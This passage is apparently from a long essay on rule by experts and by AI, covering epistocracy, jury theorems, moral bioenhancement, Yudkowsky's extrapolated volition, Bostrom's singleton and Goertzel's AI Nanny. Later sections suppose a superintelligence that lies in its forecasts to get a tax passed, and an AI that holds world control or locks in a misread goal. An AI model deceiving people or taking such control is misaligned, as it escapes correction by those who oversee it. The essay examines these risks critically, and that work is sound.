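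The most original proposal is what Brennan calls government by simulated oracle. Everyone votes, takes a short quiz on politics, and gives details such as age, income and race. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and the government enacts the estimated result.

Suppose a town votes on new bus routes funded by an income tax. Of its 600 poorer voters, 60 pass the quiz, and of its 400 richer voters, 200 pass. Among the poorer voters, the buses are supported by 80 per cent of those who pass and 50 per cent of those who fail. Among the richer voters, the figures are 35 and 25 per cent. In an ordinary election the buses get 438 votes out of 1,000 and lose. If only people who passed the quiz can vote, the buses get 118 votes out of 260, or 45 per cent, and lose again, because most of those who passed are richer. The statisticians instead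 assume that each group would vote in the same proportions as its informed members. That gives 480 votes from the poorer group and 140 from the richer one, and the buses win with 62 per cent.

The method therefore deals with the kind of bias that Estlund's critics knew how to correct. But 60 poorer people now speak for 600, and they may be unusual in other ways. Some of them may follow politics because they already care about public services, in which case their knowledge didn't make them want the buses. If only 55 per cent of the other 540 would want buses after learning just as much, the true informed vote for buses is 485, and the buses should lose. Statisticians can try to allow for such differences, but they can't be sure they have found them all. Few people could check a statistical model used to overrule a majority, whereas the losers of an ordinary election can ask for a recount.

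From the 1890s, southern American states used literacy tests, along with poll taxes and other devices, to stop black citizens from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900. The economist Suresh Naidu estimated in 2012 that such laws lowered the number of teachers per child in black schools by 10 to 23 per cent, with no clear effect on white schools. Officials ran the tests dishonestly and often passed illiterate white men. Even an honest voter exam would give politicians less reason to care about people who tend to fail it.

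Brennan expects parties to try to rig the exam. He would trust Denmark more than Italy to run one, but thinks Italy needs it more. Since nobody knows whether the results would be better, he suggests trying it first in one honestly governed state, such as New Hampshire. He also says that if members of oppressed groups fail more often, the injustice lies in their upbringing and not in the exam, just as it is not unjust to require surgeons to have medical degrees. The comparison is imperfect because people without medical degrees lose only the right to operate, while people who fail the exam would also lose some of their power to change the schools that left them unprepared.

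Public Seminar's *Against Jason Brennan's Book* (2017) argues that the only sensible and legitimate remedy for the faults of liberal democracy is to improve it. Lopez Guerra (2021) proposes an "enfranchisement lottery", in which the state would draw a random sample of citizens, help them learn about and discuss the issues, and let only them vote. He argues that there is no good reason to expect this to produce a less competent electorate than exams or a simulated oracle would. Nobody would have to decide who is wise, and a sample of a few thousand would closely resemble the public in income, race and education. Each voter would also have far more reason to pay attention. But most people would have no vote in any given election.

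### When a crowd beats an expert

Brennan moves quickly from incompetent voters to an incompetent electorate. Aristotle had already suggested that a crowd might judge better than its best member, and in 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that his theorem covers a group choosing between two options by majority vote. It assumes that one option is correct, that each voter is more likely than not to choose it (competence), and that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely (independence).

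If each of three voters is right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, more often than an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic can make a majority less reliable than a single voter. If each of the 101 voters is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time, and a large enough electorate is almost certain to be wrong. The reliability of majorities therefore depends heavily on whether Caplan is right that voters' errors lean one way. In an example sometimes used to argue that ignorance is harmless, 9,000 of 10,000 voters know nothing and vote at random. They split about evenly, so the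 1,000 informed voters decide the result. But if 56 per cent of the ignorant voters choose the wrong option, it wins by 5,040 votes to 4,960, even if every informed voter chooses the right one.

Independence is an even more doubtful assumption, because voters watch the same news and hear the same rumours. Suppose that in five cases out of six the public evidence is good and each voter has a 65 per cent chance of being right. In the sixth the evidence is misleading and the chance is 35 per cent. The average voter is still right 60 per cent of the time. But a majority of 101 voters is right in nearly all of the good cases and hardly any of the bad ones, so it is right about 83 per cent of the time, instead of the 98 per cent it would reach if voters judged independently. Adding a million voters would not help, since they would see the same misleading evidence.

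Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in basic tension. The example shows one way this can happen, since voters' remaining errors may be independent within the misleading cases, but the voters are no longer competent there. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, but that the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable still holds. The modest claim is of some use to democrats, but it also gives reason for caution about councils of experts, since ten economists who learned from the same textbook may be little more reliable than one.

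### Diversity and ability

The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a different case for groups in 2004. They put 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver tries to reach a high value using three step lengths between 1 and 12. For example, a problem-solver at point 100 with steps of 2, 5 and 11 looks at point 102 and moves there if its value is higher. She then tries her other steps in turn, and stops when none of them leads to a higher value. In a group, each member starts where the last one stopped, and they go on until nobody can find a higher value.

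Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible problem-solvers by how well they did alone. A group of the ten best reached an average value of about 92.6, while ten chosen at random reached about 94.5. The best ones tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem giving conditions under which a random group would beat the best individuals.

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result to defend democracy against epistocracy. She argues that no one can know which problems a country will face, so no one can know whose way of thinking it will need. The safest course is to include everyone, because more people will usually bring more ways of thinking. They would draw on these differences in discussion and then decide by majority vote, a step she defends partly with Condorcet's jury theorem.

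In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem on which this argument rests is trivial once the notation is removed. The "best" group is in effect many copies of one problem-solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The random group is large enough to contain someone who can help whenever the others are stuck, so it isn't surprising that it wins. She also thought that the computer experiment showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity.

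On Hong and Page's circle, the value of one point doesn't help predict the next, so there is no pattern for an expert to learn. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues reported in 2019 that when they simulated circles whose values rose and fell more smoothly, so that skill on one problem carried over to others, groups of the best performers often beat random groups. No one knows which kind of circle resembles economic policy or epidemics, and the answer may differ between them.

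Even if the result holds, Landemore needs a further argument to justify universal suffrage. Hong and Page's problem-solvers all seek the highest value and recognise a higher one when they see it, whereas citizens who disagree about whether to spend money on pensions or schools share no such standard. Brennan could also accept everything Hong and Page found and recruit a diverse group from among those who pass his exam.

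### Equality whatever the results

Everyone from Condorcet to Brennan judges democracy at least partly by its decisions. Some philosophers think this leaves out what matters most. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of a democracy's decisions cannot fully explain its authority.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that even a well-meaning elite will make laws that fit its own experience, because people disagree about justice and each of us sees society from our own position and tends to notice our own interests first. The people it governs may be right to suspect this but can't check. Christiano thinks that justice requires people to be able to see that society is treating them as equals, and that an equal vote lets them all see this even when they disagree about everything else. His argument also limits the majority,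 because a parliament that took the vote from a minority would destroy the basis of its own authority.

In two articles called "Rule Over None" (2014), Niko Kolodny argues that people have a strong claim not to be placed beneath others as inferiors. If a council governed wisely and kindly but nobody else could influence it, its subjects would be well off, but they would stand below its members much as a servant stands below a generous lord. Kolodny thinks that equal opportunity to influence political decisions protects people from this. Officials may still have more power than other people if the public keeps control of them. On this view, a central bank is acceptable if parliament can overrule it, but not if it has been given its power permanently, even if inflation would be the same.

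Brennan replies that a vote has whatever meaning people give it. Nobody feels like a second-class citizen for lack of a plumber's licence, and a society could come to see a voting licence the same way. He also points out that a single vote has almost no power, so losing one hardly puts anybody at another's mercy. This is true of one person's vote but not of a group's. When the black citizens of Louisiana lost the vote, they lost political power as well as a symbol of equal status.

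Equality doesn't favor elections over every alternative, however. Kolodny accepts that deciding by lot would also leave nobody above anybody else, so preferring a vote requires some further reason, such as better results. Lopez Guerra's lottery might also satisfy equality, at least until the draw. It is also unclear how much worse government people should accept for the sake of equality. Someone who accepts Kolodny's view might refuse to hand over a decision even if doing so would cut the public's average loss from 9 to 4. But I doubt many people would refuse if it would prevent a famine, and neither philosopher says that results count for nothing. Their argument adds to the delegation test a reason against delegating that does not weaken as the delegate improves.

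### The layperson's problem

Even if all these objections failed and people agreed to let the best expert decide, they would still have to identify that expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other. She can't simply check who is right, because she doesn't understand the questions they disagree on.

Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between experts who disagree. She can listen to them argue, although the quicker and more confident speaker may only be better at arguing. She can ask how many other experts agree with each, look at their qualifications, or find out who pays them. She can also check their records, as anyone can with astronomers who predict eclipses. Goldman thinks this last kind of evidence may be the best, which fits what Tetlock found about fame and credentials.

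The number of experts who agree on a claim can overstate the evidence for it. An expert who repeats whatever another expert says adds no evidence, and neither would a thousand more who did the same.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that agreement can be evidence even when it isn't independent, because a follower may have chosen her leader carefully. If she has always followed good scientists and ignored cranks, her choice to follow a particular scientist is some evidence that he is good, even if she never checks his work.

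Most of these tests rely partly on someone else's judgment. Qualifications help only if the university that awards them is sound, and judging that takes some expertise. A voter in Brennan's system would have the same difficulty judging the people who write the exam.

This is also where Raz's account becomes hardest to apply to government. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's directives have no value that could justify her authority if people find it as hard to identify what she requires as to weigh the reasons themselves. Much the same is true when the expert is hard to identify. If a patient had to study pharmacology for three years to tell a good doctor from a quack, she might as well choose the drug herself.

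## Waiting for better humans or a wiser machine, 2004 to 2014

People who cannot tell which expert to trust might try to produce a better judge than anyone alive, and put off the hardest decisions until they have one. Between 2004 and 2014, some philosophers and AI researchers wanted to do this by improving human character with drugs or genetic changes, and others wanted to build a machine that would work out what people should do. Neither the treatment nor the machine existed, so both groups were asking humanity to depend on something that might take decades to arrive.

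### Small-group morals and modern weapons

For most of human history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosophers Persson and Savulescu argue that human morality evolved for that life and does not suit modern conditions. People tend to care much more about their relatives and the next few months than about strangers and the next century. Yet a few governments can already destroy the world with nuclear weapons, and Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to do so this century with engineered viruses and other new technologies. In the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they also discuss climate change, which is hard for democracies to address because voters would have to make sacrifices mainly for foreigners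 and people not yet born. They doubt that education will be enough and call for urgent research into moral bioenhancement, meaning biological ways of making people more altruistic and fair.

Persson and Savulescu's argument, first published in 2008, relies on the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Most drivers could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The philosopher John Harris finds the claim totally implausible, and his *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu had used the example of a gunman who killed 32 people in a few minutes, and Schuringa probably saved nine times as many in a similar time. But as Persson and Savulescu reply, he could do so only because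 someone else had put those lives in danger. A rescuer also has to be there already, whereas a would-be killer can choose the time and place.

In the 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu also said that until moral enhancement is available, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, because it makes more powerful weapons more likely to fall into the wrong hands. Raising people's intelligence would speed up that progress. Harris took this as a proposal to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and objected that people would meanwhile die of diseases that cleverer researchers could have cured. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argued that the delay could also defeat its own purpose, because moral enhancement might itself depend on faster scientific progress. Gordon and Ragonese made a similar objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Persson and Savulescu denied proposing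 any delay. They wanted research to continue, with some of it aimed at moral enhancement, though they admitted that finding and applying the techniques would take "quite possibly too much time".

### Drugs for trust and fairness

The best-known evidence that a drug could improve people's morals came from an experiment on trust. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and his colleagues gave some volunteers a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, and gave others a placebo. Each volunteer then received 12 units of money and could send any amount of it to a stranger. The experimenters tripled what he sent, and the stranger could return as much as he liked. Forty-five per cent of the volunteers given oxytocin sent everything, compared with 21 per cent of those given the placebo.

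Later researchers mostly failed to repeat the result. The review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that six replications had failed by 2015, and that one of the original researchers then helped run a large new study with a plan registered in advance. The researchers concluded in 2020 that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". In another experiment, volunteers wrote down confidential information and chose how securely to close the envelope. Oxytocin had seemed to make them much more trusting, but Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, repeated the experiment twice and found no significant effect. Their results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

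Even a reliable trust drug might not make people behave better. In Kosfeld's experiment, oxytocin did not make the strangers return more money, so a dishonest stranger would have gained if the other person had taken it.

*What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* lists other drugs that supporters of moral bioenhancement cited. Among them are propranolol, a heart drug that seemed to reduce unconscious racial bias, and antidepressants that raise serotonin levels and seemed to make people more cooperative. It is not always clear whether an effect is an improvement. *Normal Human Variation* describes a study in which people who took the antidepressant citalopram were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. Someone who thinks such killing is always wrong will call this an improvement, but greater reluctance to harm anyone directly could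 lead to millions of deaths if a terrorist is about to release a lethal virus.

Persson and Savulescu also relied on indirect evidence. They inferred that altruism and fairness have a biological basis because identical twins tend to have a similar sense of justice, and because women on average seem to have more empathy than men and commit fewer murders. This is plausible, but a biological basis does not guarantee a treatment. Height has one too, and no pill can make a healthy adult taller. Their clearest example of a treatment that works is hormonal castration, which lowers paedophiles' risk of offending by reducing their sex drive but does not give them more concern for other people. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), they deny having promised a "magic bullet" and describe biomedical methods as one possible complement to cultural and social measures.

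### Freedom to do wrong

Harris argues that people deserve credit for doing good only if they could have done otherwise. He cites Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand "though free to fall". He would rather rely on education and on raising people's general intelligence. For example, he thinks evidence and argument can correct the false beliefs that racists usually hold, whereas a drug that weakened hostile feelings might also weaken justified anger at a torturer.

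Persson and Savulescu answer the point about freedom with a dilemma. If people can be free even when causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that causes them to do what they think right leaves them as free as before. If freedom requires choices that nothing determines, no treatment can be completely effective, because some of those choices will remain. They add that a thoroughly decent person finds it psychologically impossible to commit murder, and nobody thinks she is a robot for that reason. The second half is weaker, since a treatment could leave people some undetermined choices and still take away many others.

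Harris's objection is more persuasive when it concerns power over other people. A woman who becomes kinder through her own efforts and one whose government has secretly medicated her may end up with the same motives, but only the second is under someone else's control. Persson and Savulescu have also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from deciding to commit atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they reply to Harris that such a machine would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies taking away the rest. Police already restrict murderers for the same reason. But a police force depends on many officers, who can refuse an order. Whoever wrote the God Machine's list of atrocities could add joining a strike to it, and nobody would be able to decide to object.

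### Unimproved people in charge

If people are too selfish and short-sighted to handle nuclear weapons, it is hard to see why anyone should trust them with a technique for changing human character. People with the faults that need treating would have to choose the treatment, test it and decide who gets it. Andersson (2014) points out this circularity in the title of his paper, *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*.

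A defender can reply that people often know their own weaknesses and take steps against them. An alcoholic who wants to stop needs only one sober morning to start taking a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. This reply fits Persson and Savulescu's view that people often know what is right but lack the motivation to do it. It works less well for the faults they emphasise most, since a man who thinks foreigners matter less than his neighbours does not believe he has anything to cure.

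Voluntary treatment would also miss the most dangerous people. Suppose a million people know how to make a lethal virus and ten of them want to release it. If 99 per cent of the million accept a perfect treatment, and the ten are as willing as everyone else to take it, an average of only 0.1 would-be killers would remain. But if half of the ten refuse, five remain. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu therefore concluded that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. Governments would then have to enforce it, including those whose short-sightedness was part of the case for the treatment. Germany's compulsory sterilisations in the 1930s show how much harm compulsory treatment by governments can do.

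Improvement might proceed in small steps, with people made slightly better by one treatment choosing the next. This would help if the first treatment did make people better. But if it made them more obedient instead of fairer, they might see nothing wrong with taking more of it.

### Intelligence first

Harris wanted more intelligent people so that they could solve humanity's problems in general. In the 2020s a few AI researchers proposed raising human intelligence as a condition for building superhuman AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, called for an international halt to work on such AI. They favoured raising human intelligence in the meantime, hoping that cleverer researchers could find a way to control superhuman AI, which nobody today knows how to do.

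Embryo selection is the method closest to practical use. Parents having fertility treatment produce several embryos, a laboratory estimates each one's likely traits from its genes, and the parents pick one. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that picking the best of ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by an average of about 11.5 points, assuming the laboratory could measure the relevant genetic differences perfectly. Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 points with the much cruder predictions available in 2019. In 2024 one American company was telling customers to expect more than six points, and by 2025 others were openly selling similar tests. Editing an embryo's genes could in principle achieve more, but many countries forbid pregnancies with edited embryos. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced about $30 million for research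 on embryo editing, which it says is aimed at preventing disease.

A child selected as an embryo and born in 2026 will be 25 in 2051, and no known treatment makes healthy adults much more intelligent. The proposal therefore depends on governments holding back AI for decades. Raising intelligence may help during such a halt, but the children will grow up too late to help bring it about. Persson and Savulescu's warning applies here too, because some of the cleverer researchers might build the dangerous machine sooner.

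### What people would want if they knew more

Two decades earlier, Yudkowsky had hoped that the machine could do much of this thinking itself. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asks what goal programmers should give an AI far more intelligent than they are. He rejects any short list of moral principles because whoever wrote it would leave out something people care about. For example, an AI that followed a rule to keep people safe might do so by taking away their liberty.

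His alternative begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes and wants the diamond that is in one of them. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition, what he would want if he knew the facts, is for box B. The AI would estimate everyone's volition on everything. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, had become the sort of people they would like to be, and had developed together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky calls the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

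The AI would have to allow for three difficulties, which Yudkowsky calls spread, muddle and distance. Spread means that some wishes are impossible to predict. Muddle means that some contradict each other, as when a man would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain a future wish to the person as he is now. In the essay, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the predictions became too chaotic, it would have to call a programmer or shut itself down.

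Everyone alive would count, and the programmers would have no more say than anybody else. Yudkowsky defends this by imagining al-Qaeda members who are writing such an AI, know they might be mistaken, and ask what advice they would give an atheist American programmer in their position. He would refuse if they told him to obey the Qur'an. They could more reasonably ask him to base the AI on what all of humanity would want after learning and thinking more, since they expect that humanity would then choose Islam. The American expects a different answer, but he can give them the same advice.

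This is close to Brennan's simulated oracle, in which statisticians estimate how people would vote if they understood politics. It also resembles Raz's account of authority, since the AI would act on reasons people already have or would come to accept. But Raz wanted people to be able to recognise a legitimate authority, and they could not easily check an estimate of what they would think after centuries of growing wiser. Yudkowsky says a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere. He trusts an AI to go further only if it has been shown to do better.

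LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists, among the main objections, that the plan could fail because people's wishes never converge. The AI would then do little, which is disappointing but safe. It would be more worrying if wishes converged because of the method the programmers chose. Suppose a woman will always oppose hunting if she hears the case for animal rights before she learns to enjoy hunting, but will always defend it if she learns to hunt first. The AI has to pick an order, and that choice determines which view it attributes to her. Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers' choices may have a huge effect on the result.

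Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and either approve it or stop the AI. But people from 1800 would have found much about the America of 2000 horrifying, including marriages between black and white people. A judge from today might likewise reject a future because it was morally better than the present. Without a judge, however, a programming mistake could go unchecked, and he leaves open whether to appoint one.

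Two days after writing the first version, he decided that he had confused a way of asking humanity what kind of AI, government or constitution it wanted with a permanent way of running the world. He called the essay obsolete but kept the idea for the first purpose, although LessWrong gives the impression that he had given up on the idea itself. In 2022 he wrote that values this complex were far beyond what anyone could build into a first superhuman AI.

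### One authority for the whole world

An AI that carried out humanity's wishes everywhere would be what Bostrom (2005) calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* defines this as a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. The definition does not specify what the singleton would decide or whose interests it would serve.

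Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve problems that separate states cannot. Two rival countries may both prefer to stop building a weapon, but neither can safely stop first. A singleton, as an authority above both, could make them stop together. It could also prevent one country or company from using a technological lead to dominate everyone else.

The danger of a singleton is that people would have no other government to turn to. Suppose that any government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. If the world has 100 equally large states whose fates are independent, about ten of them will become tyrannies. A singleton has a 10 per cent chance of imposing tyranny on everybody. The average number of people living under tyranny is the same in both cases, but a tyrannical singleton has no neighbours to take in refugees, set a better example or intervene. Bostrom adds that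 surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argued that if some future invention made it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation, stopping them might require intensive surveillance and much stronger global government. He acknowledged that such powers could themselves lead to disaster.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposes a singleton meant to be temporary, an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies and help to abolish disease and scarcity. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its own goals, or from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.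 Within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI, and in the meantime people would work out what kind of superhuman AI they wanted.

Goertzel thinks such a machine is needed because nobody can halt technological progress, and people will become less and less able to monitor it. If America stopped developing AI, he says, China and Russia would see an opportunity. The same rivalry makes the AI Nanny hard to create, since creating it peacefully would require the most powerful governments to cooperate more closely than they do now. Governments that could agree to give a machine control over all of them might also be able to agree to stop building dangerous machines. Goertzel could answer that a promise to stop needs someone to enforce it, and that the AI would enforce it better than human inspectors. He also mentions that one party might install the AI without asking anyone else,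 in which case everyone else would be governed by a machine without having any say in its instructions.

Goertzel admits that the AI might misinterpret its goals. He would tell it to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood, but it could misunderstand that instruction too. Its protection against changing its goals would then preserve the mistake. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully superhuman AI safe. If they are right, an AI Nanny would save little time.

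In the 2011 essay, Goertzel thought a permanent or very long ban on new technologies was undesirable. His article the next year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would prevent superhuman AI forever. He has since devoted much of his effort to decentralised AI, and in 2017 he helped found SingularityNET, a network meant to keep AI out of any single owner's control. It is hard to imagine an AI Nanny doing its job if no single owner controlled AI.

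### Deferring to a superior mind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom stated the superiority premise in its simplest form. According to the EA Forum's summary, his principle of epistemic deference holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

Taken literally, this is only epistemic delegation, so people could believe the machine's forecast about a new tax and still vote against it. They also need to know that the machine is telling them what it believes. A superintelligence with perfect knowledge and its own reasons for wanting the tax could give whatever forecast would get it passed, and people who knew much less would struggle to catch it lying.

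Bostrom also applies the principle to moral questions. He argues that programmers should give a superintelligence a method for finding better moral views than their own, which are probably mistaken in ways nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky's proposal is one such method. Another is to tell the machine to do whatever is morally right, but Bostrom warns that morality might require sacrificing humanity for some greater good. He therefore suggests a compromise in which the machine does what humanity would want, provided that this is morally permissible.

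Deferring to a machine's beliefs about what is good comes close to handing it power if the machine is built to act on those beliefs. People then have no separate decision left to make, unless they have kept some way to stop it.

### What waiting costs

Suppose, for illustration, that present institutions carry a 1 per cent risk of global catastrophe each year, and that a better decision-maker will arrive in 30 years and end the risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe until then is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent, which leaves a 26 per cent risk. If reforms immediately halve the yearly risk, the 30-year risk falls to 14 per cent. If the reforms take ten years to work, it still falls to 18 per cent. The hope of a much better decision-maker is therefore no reason to neglect the institutions that have to keep people alive in the meantime.

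Reform might take money and talent from building the better decision-maker. But at half the yearly risk, people could wait 60 years instead of 30 before the total risk reached 26 per cent, so reform would have to delay the new decision-maker by 30 years to cancel its benefit.

Reform also makes it safer to wait. Suppose that a handover today would have a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that ten more years of research would cut this to 20 per cent. Handing over now gives humanity a 70 per cent chance of survival, and waiting ten years under present institutions gives it only slightly more, 72 per cent. If reform halved the yearly risk of catastrophe from the start, waiting would give it 76 per cent. People under badly run governments have more reason to gamble on an unsafe machine, so those who fear such a machine should want better governments.

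The strongest reply is that reform may be impossible. Persson and Savulescu would say that voters, whose sympathies evolved in the Stone Age, will not support governments that look after strangers and future generations. Goertzel says that regulators are already too slow to keep up with technology. If they are right, the 14 per cent does not exist.

But reform can be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose an attempt would delay the better decision-maker by a year whether or not it succeeded. On the same figures, the attempt would reduce the total risk if it had more than about a 6 per cent chance of immediately halving the yearly risk. The case for waiting also depends on some cooperation from the same voters and governments, who would have to fund moral enhancement and use it fairly, or keep rival countries from rushing out an unsafe machine.

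Persson and Savulescu cite the eradication of smallpox to show how much effort it takes to save lives, since the World Health Organization's campaign lasted from 1967 to 1977 and had to reach every country, including the worst governed. The campaign is also some evidence that people can cooperate without first becoming more moral, because they carried out a worldwide project to benefit strangers during the Cold War, with Soviet and American support. Smallpox was an easier case than climate change, because nobody made a fortune from the disease. But governments that cannot make oil companies accept a loss are unlikely to persuade one another to put their armies under a machine's control.

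## The first defences of an AI technocracy and the replies, 2016 to 2022

While Bostrom and Goertzel were describing machines that did not exist, tax offices and courts were already using much simpler programs to pick people for audits and to advise on bail. These programs made rule by machine a more practical question, and between 2016 and 2022 several philosophers and political scientists argued about it in detail. Many of their objections concern faults that engineers might fix, so it helps to ask whether each would still apply to a perfect system, one that always finds the policy that best serves its goals and can explain every decision in words any citizen can follow.

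### Danaher's warehouse

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that public decisions can lose legitimacy when people cannot understand or influence them, even if the decisions are good. He uses "algocracy" to mean government through computer algorithms, which does not require machines to seize power. A tax office is partly an algocracy if a program picks out suspicious returns and an inspector decides whom to audit. It is closer to a full algocracy if the program sends out summonses unless an inspector stops it, and it becomes a full algocracy if no inspector can stop it.

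Danaher's main example is Amazon's warehouses. Staff in an ordinary warehouse shelve books with books and lamps with lamps, so anyone can learn where things are. Under Amazon's "chaotic storage", a program assigns each item to wherever there is room, and workers need its directions to find anything. The system saves space and time, and the workers know what it is for, but they cannot follow how it works. Danaher worries that as governments adopt useful programs one by one, people could come to depend on them in the same way without understanding them.

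He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. He thinks a state that uses force against people must let them examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, though not every line of code. Telling citizens only what a program is for, such as finding likely tax evaders, is therefore not enough. He also doubts that programmers could solve the problem by writing clearer programs, because companies and governments keep many programs secret, machine-learning programs work out their own rules from data, and each program interacts with others that different teams wrote.

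One response is to stop using such systems. Danaher thinks this would be difficult, because they are everywhere and people hardly notice them, and might also be wrong. For example, tax evasion takes money from public services, and an understaffed tax office may catch more of it if it used a program. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation could also protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudices. Danaher does not fully accept this, since programmers can build their own prejudices into a program, but he thinks that fairer procedures and better results might justify some loss of understanding.

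The other response is to keep the systems and help people keep up with them. Danaher considers four ways of doing this and doubts that any would be enough alone. The first is human review, which had been a right in European law since 1995. Review achieves little if the reviewer cannot understand the program, and if only experts can, power passes to them. Second, drugs or implants might make everyone as clever as the cleverest people alive, but they still could not follow a program that compares billions of records. Third, citizens could record officials with their own cameras, but the recordings would not explain a program's calculations. Finally, everyone could have a personal AI assistant. Danaher points out that in chess, teams of people and computers did best when the people deferred to the computers, and top players could be a handicap because they kept second-guessing the machine. He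 fears that citizens would likewise end up just taking their assistants' advice.

The comparison with chess may be too pessimistic. A chess player who wants only to win loses nothing by deferring to a computer. But a woman who asks an assistant why the state cut her benefit wants to understand the answer, and she can check parts of it against her payslips. Danaher's best hope is to combine two of the remedies. The law would limit governments to programs that the ablest people can understand, and enhancement would raise everyone else to their level. He admits the enhancement may not arrive in time.

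A perfect system would meet his demand for understanding but not his demand for participation, because people could understand its decisions but have no influence over them. Nor could anyone read every explanation. If a government made 10,000 decisions a day and each explanation took ten minutes to read, one day's explanations would take nearly 1,700 hours. But people could look up the decisions that affected them, and nobody reads all of today's regulations either.

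### Sætra's magical box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Norwegian political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether political objections of this kind are enough to rule out government by AI. He imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it clearly outperforms human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it arrives at its policies. Sætra asks whether the society should use the box.

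Sætra's case for saying yes has three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, which politics must first identify. The second is that it should implement the policies that score best by those values. The third, a limited form of the superiority premise, is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering, social policy and economics. Sætra does not claim that the third premise is true yet, and says that readers may treat his paper as "null and void" until it is. He assumes improved versions of existing machine learning, not superintelligence. One of his examples is the AI Economist, a program that designed taxes for a simulated economy.

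These premises do not quite justify rule by AI, because a parliament could implement the best policies by passing whatever the box recommends. Suppose each decision is between two policies and the box picks the better one 90 per cent of the time. If parliament overrules a fifth of its choices at random, the country gets the better policy only 74 per cent of the time. But if parliament overrules half of the box's mistakes and 5 per cent of its correct choices, the figure is 90.5 per cent, slightly better than the box alone. So Sætra also needs a version of the unreliability premise. He has to show that politicians are bad at judging advice, which is a different failing from being bad at devising policies.

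Sætra considers five objections, beginning with Aristotle's idea that people are political animals who cannot flourish without taking part in politics. He replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that most people take little part in politics now. He also thinks more people could take part if a machine worked out the details, because politics would then mostly concern values. The objection would apply even to a system that made perfect policy, because it concerns what citizens do with their lives.

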